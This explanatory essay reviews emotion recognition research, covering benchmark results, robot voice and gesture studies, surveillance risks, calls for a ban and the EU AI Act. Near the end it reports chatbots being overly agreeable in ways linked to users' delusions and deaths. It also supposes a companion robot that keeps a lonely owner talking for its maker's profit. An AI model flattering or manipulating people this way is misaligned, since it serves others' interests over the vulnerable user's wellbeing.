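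Lei, Yang and colleagues (2024), working independently at Fudan University, also used EMOTIC in *Large Vision-Language Models as Emotion Recognizers in Context Awareness*. They argue that emotion recognition has no exact correct answer, because people interpret the same image differently. Their results also show how much a score depends on how it is calculated. The older network trained on EMOTIC had an F1 score of 46.0 when they pooled all the labels, which favours common emotions, but only 21.4 when they weighted every emotion equally. Etesam and colleagues, who also weighted emotions equally, obtained 28.8 for what is meant to be the same network. A difference of a few points between models in different papers may therefore mean very little.

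None of these scores measures what current models can do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Vision are several generations old, and newer models may well use context better. The 2026 tests by Azari and colleagues used newer models, but on synthetic faces with no scene around them, so they don't show how much such models would gain from seeing the present, the friend or the people staring in the cinema. Running the cinema test on a current model would be easy, but a fair test would need new photographs, since EMOTIC has been public for years and its images may be in the training data.

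### Voice and movement

A voice can supply some of the context that a face lacks. When Akhyani and colleagues prepared their real clips, annotators sometimes could not tell disgust from confusion until they heard the sound. The soundtrack contains both words and tone of voice, so it is unclear which of them helped.

In her doctoral research in Kyoto, Lim studied tone and movement without meaningful words. In *Towards expressive musical robots*, Lim, Ogata and Okuno (2012) tested whether the four qualities of the DESIRE model could carry an emotion between gesture, voice and music. The qualities are speed, intensity (how abruptly a sound or movement begins), regularity (how smooth or rough it is) and extent (for a gesture, how much space it takes up). People identified the emotion they perceived in a human performance and in a robot's version of it.

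In the first experiment, four students acted out happiness, sadness, anger and fear in front of a depth camera, using scenarios such as having just won the lottery. The system measured the speed, acceleration and reach of their hands and used these values to make a synthetic voice say an ordinary sentence about going to the store. People who saw the happy gestures chose "happiness" 53% of the time, and people who heard the corresponding voice chose it 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Sadness and anger also carried over from gesture to voice, but fear did not. Students acting out fear had moved backwards in irregular bursts, which the three measures could not capture, so the researchers added a measure of regularity.

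The gestures were ambiguous. Viewers sometimes mistook joyful jumping for anger, and they often mistook thankful gestures towards the sky for grief. They recognised happiness best in a dance. The students had all received the same instruction, but they performed happiness in four different ways.

In the second experiment, 20 Japanese men watched a simulated NAO robot repeat one arm movement in styles derived from 16 voice recordings of professional German actors. They identified all four emotions more often than chance, though they had trouble separating happiness from anger. In the third experiment, NAO played a theremin, an electronic instrument played without touching it. Listeners recognised sadness in one performance 62% of the time and fear in another 53%, but they did not reliably recognise happiness or anger. The theremin's eerie sound probably contributed to these results, since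 listeners chose sadness or fear for about two thirds of all the performances.

Japanese viewers recognised emotions in a robot's arm movements that were based on German voices, which is some evidence that these cues cross cultures. The evidence is limited because the viewers had only four words to choose from and the researchers used only recordings that at least 80% of German listeners had already identified correctly. Lim, Ogata and Okuno also acknowledge that acted portrayals are more extreme than natural ones. Their experiments show that speed and abruptness can communicate an emotion when someone is trying to communicate it, but in everyday life a person may speak quickly just because they are in a hurry.

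The laboratory's recent work on speech also relies on acting. For *BERSting at the Screams* (2025), Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues, including Lim, had 98 professional actors record themselves at home on their phones. The actors spoke, shouted and screamed nonsense phrases such as "ripped ocean jumper" while expressing anger, joy, fear, disgust, surprise, sadness or no emotion. They also moved the phone in steps from beside the face to the far side of a wall. The recordings total 4,526 clips, or about 3.75 hours of speech, and a listener can learn almost nothing about the emotion from the words.

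The best of three speech emotion models was right about 32% of the time, and the other two between 20% and 24%. Guessing among seven labels would give about 14%. The researchers had fitted the last stage of the best model to their own recordings, which helped its score, but they still call its accuracy unacceptable for real-world use. The phone's distance made surprisingly little difference until it was outside the room. Shouting reduced accuracy more, especially for neutral and sad speech. One model not trained on these recordings classified most of a four-emotion subset as anger, presumably because loud speech is often angry in ordinary training data.

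The labels in this dataset are the emotions that the actors were told to express, and no listeners have yet checked whether they succeeded. While cleaning the data, the annotators noticed that some actors showed sadness by sobbing, which was easy to confuse with joy or anger. A model that gives the "wrong" answer for such a clip may agree with most human listeners. The 32% therefore measures how well the model identifies the emotion the actor was told to express, and cannot be compared directly with the 39% for captions, which measures agreement with onlookers. The three models are also small and specialised, so the result does not show what the large general-purpose systems of 2026 can do with a voice.

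In ordinary conversation, a system could also use the speaker's words if it could make them out. Tuttösí and colleagues found that the best transcription model they tested, a version of OpenAI's Whisper, had a word error rate of 23% for unshouted speech and 37% for shouting, and 22% for neutral speech and 39% for sad speech. Real sentences are easier to transcribe than nonsense, but this pattern is a problem for emotion recognition because the words are hardest to recover in some of the speech where they would help most.

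## Misuse, overclaiming and the case for continuing the research

Lim's reasons for continuing to work on emotion recognition are spread over an essay, talk abstracts and co-authored papers. Put together, they form an argument with four premises:

1. Machines should adapt to the way people express themselves, so that people need not adapt to machines.
2. A machine that can read expressions can be more helpful.
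3. Current systems fail some people more than others.
4. Better data and more context can reduce these failures.

If all four are true, researchers have good reason to keep improving the systems. Critics have an answer to each of them.

### Who adapts to whom

Lim wrote an essay for the digital magazine Canadian Filipino Net around 2019 or 2020, when she was expecting a child. Voice assistants such as Alexa seemed to her the opposite of the expressive, joking Canadian-Filipino household she grew up in, because they spoke in a monotone and gave people only a few seconds to finish a sentence. She wondered whether children who learned to interact this way would become like robots, and said she wanted to bring devices "closer to humanity, rather than forcing us to act more like robots". In the abstract of her 2022 Cambridge talk, *Social Signals in the Wild*, she extends this aim to gestures,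 gaze and facial expressions "across cultures".

Some of her complaints have simpler remedies. A voice assistant can wait longer for the end of a sentence, or speak with more varied intonation, without labelling anyone's emotions.

A more serious objection is that emotion recognition can make people adapt to machines. Kerry McInerney, a researcher in AI ethics, argues in the podcast episode *Hot Take: Does AI Know How You Feel?* that the technology industry expects people to adapt their behaviour to its designs. She has a friend who enjoys concerts but stands through them with his arms crossed, never smiling. A system that relies on smiles to detect happiness would misjudge him, and if something important depended on the result, he would have to learn to smile for it. This already happens in hiring. According to *Scientific American*'s *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, AI interviews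 became so common in South Korea that job coaches had clients practise for them.

Lim's aim is still a good one, but it only justifies emotion recognition where people lose nothing by being hard to read.

### The restaurant robot

Akhyani and colleagues, including Lim, give an example that meets this condition. A robot in a restaurant sees a customer look confused by the menu and offers to answer questions. If the robot is wrong, the customer says "no, thank you". The robot also doesn't need to know what the customer feels, since a puzzled look is reason enough to offer help.

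Mistakes would be fairly common. The network from their simulated-face study labelled 18 of 150 outside clips of angry or disgusted people as confused, or 9 after it had also trained on synthetic faces. The best version's errors on their own clips included a person who hardly moved, one who turned their head and one who raised a hand to their face, all of which people do while reading a menu. An angry customer might not welcome an offer to explain the menu, but a human waiter can make the same mistake.

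It is harder to say whether reading people's faces adds much to simply asking them. *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, by Hatice Gunes and Nikhil Churamani of the University of Cambridge, describes an experiment in which a robot waiter learned how to approach and position itself near people, using either their facial expressions or their spoken responses as feedback. The 21 participants found both versions more enjoyable and sociable than a robot that did not adapt to them. But they preferred the one that learned from speech, and rated it significantly higher for understanding and adapting to what they said. The experiment did not test a robot that used both kinds of feedback, as a human waiter does.

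Gunes and Churamani also cite a study in which adding social and adaptive behaviour to a robot tutor did not significantly improve children's learning about prime numbers. However, the roboticist Ayanna Howard told *Scientific American* that she uses expression recognition in robots that teach social behaviour to children with autism. When the robot detects an angry face, it changes its movements to calm the situation. She accepts that the recognition will sometimes be wrong, and considers "more than random right" good enough to be useful.

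The evidence supports a modest version of Lim's second premise: reading expressions can improve an interaction, but the benefit depends on the task. A fair test in the restaurant would compare the expression-reading robot with one that asks every customer after a minute whether they need help.

### Unequal failures and how to fix them

The least controversial part of the argument is that systems fail some people more than others. In *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*, Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, describes a system his group built that used facial expressions to classify workers as engaged or disengaged. It wrongly classified Black participants as disengaged more often than white ones. *Scientific American* describes a test of two commercial services on photographs of basketball players, in which one service, Face++, labelled Black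 players angry twice as often as white players.

Some critics see a bigger problem than unequal accuracy. In *The Infopolitics of feeling* (2024), McInerney and Os Keyes argue that facial emotion recognition encodes culturally "correct" ways of expressing emotion, which people have historically used to define who counts as fully human. Their evidence is a close reading of the autobiography of Rana el Kaliouby, co-founder of the emotion recognition company Affectiva. In their view, the book presents autistic people as unfeeling and Chinese people as inscrutable, and Affectiva's technology as the cure. More varied training data would not answer this objection if designers still treated one way of showing emotion as the standard. However, one founder's autobiography is limited evidence about a whole field, and Lim assumes in her cross-cultural studies that no single standard exists.

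Two experiments give some support to the last premise, that data and context can reduce the failures. Synthetic faces improved accuracy in the simulated-face study, and removing context from captions lowered it in the 2023 caption experiment by Yang and colleagues. The notice for a later talk by Lim at Simon Fraser University refers to analysing non-verbal communication "in context" and adds "controllability" and "transparency" to her aims.

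But Gunes and Churamani warn that gains in accuracy don't matter if a system measures the wrong signals. In one study, Gunes and her co-authors put a heart-rate sensor on the chests of 30 people playing a memory game, and a muscle sensor on the arm they played with. When the game became hard, the players visibly tensed the other hand, which had no sensor. More data from the existing sensors would not have captured that.

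In another project, models trained on public face datasets gave labels such as "surprise" to people concentrating on a task. The researchers then trained models on recordings of people doing work-like tasks. These models could infer the people's apparent emotion, though performance varied with the task and setting. This supports a narrower form of Lim's premise. Developers can reduce failures with data from the setting where they will use the system, but they may need new data for each new setting.

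Using context also reduces privacy, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. To infer why someone is frowning, a system has to record where they are, what they are doing and who is with them.

### What sellers promise

Gratch calls systems that label a face without regard to the physical, social or cultural setting "context-ignorant". His main complaint is about how companies sell them. Affectiva advertised that it could tell clients "how your customers and viewers feel" from video of a face. In its documentation, it claimed only that the software copies what onlookers who also don't know the context would say the face shows.

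Gratch thinks such software can still be useful. In a large study that Affectiva supported, facial reactions helped predict whether people liked an advertisement, and predictions were best when the system also knew the type of product and the viewer's country. But only 17% of the video frames showed any expression, so the method needed a panel of people watching the same advertisement and could not determine whether a particular viewer liked it. This study does not support a company's claim that it can identify one angry customer.

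Gunes and Churamani make a similar criticism of social robots. Manufacturers supply the robots with emotion software that buyers cannot inspect, and sellers use it as a selling point. Their example is Pepper, which one seller's website advertised as "recognising emotions on your face". This claim goes well beyond the partial recognition of posed expressions that Gunes and Churamani describe. Lim worked on Pepper, but the advertising claim is the seller's.

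Lim's wording varies. Etesam and colleagues, including Lim, explicitly say they do not claim to recognize felt emotion, whereas the abstract of her Cambridge talk refers to understanding "emotions, mental states, and attitudes". The abstract describes a research goal, not a product, but a reader could easily take it as a promise to detect what people feel.

### Surveillance and the 2023 ethics statement

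In the ethics statement of the caption study, Yang, Lim and their colleagues write that software able to detect negative emotions accurately could help authorities carry out surveillance for "intervention and restriction of autonomy". They say they do not condone using their research for this. The concern is realistic because the study's photographs include people at protests, at funerals and in war.

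The important word in the statement is "accurately". Developers can answer critics who call emotion recognition invalid by building better systems, but those systems are also better at surveillance. Suppose police scan a protest of 10,000 people, 500 of whom look angry. A poor system flags 60% of the angry-looking people and 10% of the others, a total of 1,250 people, about three quarters of them by mistake. An improved system flags 95% of the angry-looking people and 1% of the others, a total of 570 people, about 83% of them correctly. In this invented example, the improvement spares 855 people a false label but exposes another 175 to police attention for looking angry, which is not a crime.

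Whether a use is acceptable therefore depends on more than accuracy. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, lists harms that occur "even when the System Works as Designed" and gives the suppression of dissidents as an example of misuse. He holds that machines can never infer a person's true emotional state but can infer enough to be useful, and that they need some of this ability to interact with people respectfully. He also accepts that they will cause some harm. Inaccurate systems can be harmful too, since an authority that believes the advertising may act on false labels.

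A disclaimer can do little about any of this once the method is public. The caption paper includes its prompt and the physical signals it used, and the language model was a commercial product. A police force could copy the method without the researchers' approval. The statement does put the co-authors on record, so others can hold them to it and they would find it harder to accept such work later. Reviewers and students who read it also learn that surveillance is a foreseeable use. Mohammad warns of "ethics washing", and a disclaimer with no further action would be open to that charge.

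Researchers have more control before they publish. They can restrict access to data, as EMOTIC's owners do by requiring people to request it, or attach conditions to trained models. They can also choose their problems with misuse in mind. The caption study covered only negative emotions, and a surveillance agency would most want to detect anger and fear in photographs of strangers. It would have much less use for detecting confusion in a customer standing in front of a robot.

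### Emotional intelligence without empathy

In her 2026 interview with Brooks, Lim describes a different danger, which comes from the machine itself. She distinguishes emotional intelligence, or skill with emotions, from empathy, which for her means a robot has compassion and puts the person's needs first. A machine could have "high emotional intelligence but no empathy", a combination she says is associated in humans with manipulation or even psychopathy.

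A companion robot that detects its owner is lonely, for example, could suggest calling a friend, or it could keep the owner talking because its maker earns money from longer conversations. Better emotion recognition makes both responses more effective. They differ in whose interests the robot serves, which tests of recognition accuracy don't measure.

Lim uses "empathy" less consistently when she discusses chatbots. She says that systems like ChatGPT have shown "too much empathy", becoming so agreeable that people have linked them to delusions, hospitalisations and, in extreme cases, deaths. A chatbot that agrees with someone's delusion is not putting that person's needs first, so by her own definition it has too little empathy, despite its excessive warmth.

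She also worries about attachment. She says that when the company behind the household robot Jibo went under, the children who loved it felt as if their robot had died. She wants policy to establish where entertainment ends and a health problem begins. To give policymakers evidence, she is preparing a proposal to study what happens in the brain when people interact with an AI, and whether these interactions are harmful or could be made less so.

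These remarks concern companion machines, and only some of them apply to emotion recognition in general. The warning about manipulation applies wherever a system reads people and then tries to influence them, as a sales robot might. The worry about attachment does not apply to a camera that people never interact with. A brain study would not show how often a hiring system misreads candidates or what police do with emotion labels. Policymakers would need other evidence, such as error rates from real deployments and records of what happened to the people labelled. Lim also does not say in these remarks what should happen while the evidence is missing, whereas supporters of a ban have a definite answer.

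### Calls for a ban

Lim has taken no public position on banning emotion recognition. In its *2019 AI Now Report*, the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, recommended that regulators ban the technology in important decisions about people's lives, and that companies stop deploying it in the meantime. Its examples were job interviews and hiring, insurance prices, assessments of patients' pain, and student performance. The institute's reason was that the science is contested, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the technology.

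McInerney goes further, calling emotion recognition in the podcast her prime example of something she would want "completely banned". She says it has no scientific basis, that she has never seen a good use for it, and that the money would do more good elsewhere, though she invites listeners to send her counterexamples. Her article with Keyes makes the historical and political argument, but its abstract does not propose a ban.

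Gratch calls bans misguided and complains that the AI Now report quoted him misleadingly in support of one. He argues that "affect" includes lasting conditions such as depression, so a ban read literally could stop doctors from using validated questionnaires to find patients at risk. This is a good reason to word a ban carefully, but it doesn't justify letting employers score job applicants' faces. Gratch is also sceptical of claims about individuals, so his dispute with AI Now is more about the remedy than about what a face can reveal.

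Lim's argument is compatible with AI Now's proposed ban on using emotion recognition in important decisions, because her restaurant robot makes none. AI Now's demand that companies stop deploying the technology in the meantime could affect the robot, depending on how broadly one reads it. Lim's argument conflicts directly with McInerney's position. If the robot proved useful in a fair test, it would be the kind of counterexample McInerney asks for, but it would not justify emotion recognition in hiring or policing. The case for banning those uses is stronger, because people usually cannot refuse them and a mistake can deprive someone of a job or their freedom.

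### The European rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions. Systems intended for medical or safety reasons are exempt. A recital to the Act, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits this exemption to systems marketed "strictly" for those reasons, such as therapeutic use.

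The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time to meet its separate rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date when those rules start to apply to the uses listed in Annex III, which include emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover. The European Parliament's research service, in a summary updated in October 2026, expects the whole Act to be in effect in 2028.

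The ban covers only part of AI Now's list. It prohibits emotion recognition in recruitment and student assessment, but not in setting insurance prices. It also does not rule out pain assessment, because the European Commission's guidelines treat pain as a physical state and not an emotion, as CMS notes in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*. The ban does not cover police scanning a protest, the kind of misuse that Yang and colleagues warned about. Other laws might, since a system outside the ban can still be unlawful under data protection rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

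A restaurant is a workplace, so the rules for the robot depend on whose face it reads. The non-binding guidelines include a close parallel, described in Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*, in which a call centre may use voice recognition to track its customers' anger or impatience, provided it does not track its employees' emotions at the same time. By the same reasoning, the robot may look for confusion in customers. But its camera will also see the waiters, so the software would have to discard their faces before labelling any emotions. The restaurant would also have to tell customers that the system was operating, under Article 50 transparency duties that have applied since 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

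If the restaurant turned the robot towards its staff, most of this freedom would disappear. The law firm Wiggin gives a closely similar example of a system the Act prohibits, one that infers from an employee's face or gestures that they are angry with a customer. A manager who only wanted to help an upset waiter would still be breaking the rule. Detecting that a waiter was dangerously tired would be different, because the guidelines also count fatigue as a physical state.

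Confusion, the signal that Akhyani and colleagues chose, is harder to classify. Freshfields lists anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust from the guidelines, but these are only examples, so a restaurant might break the law by using a robot that notices when a new waiter is puzzled by an order. The legal risk would be lower if the restaurant used the robot only to train the waiter. The guidelines allow this, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, as long as the data do not reach human resources staff and cannot affect the waiter's assessment or promotion.
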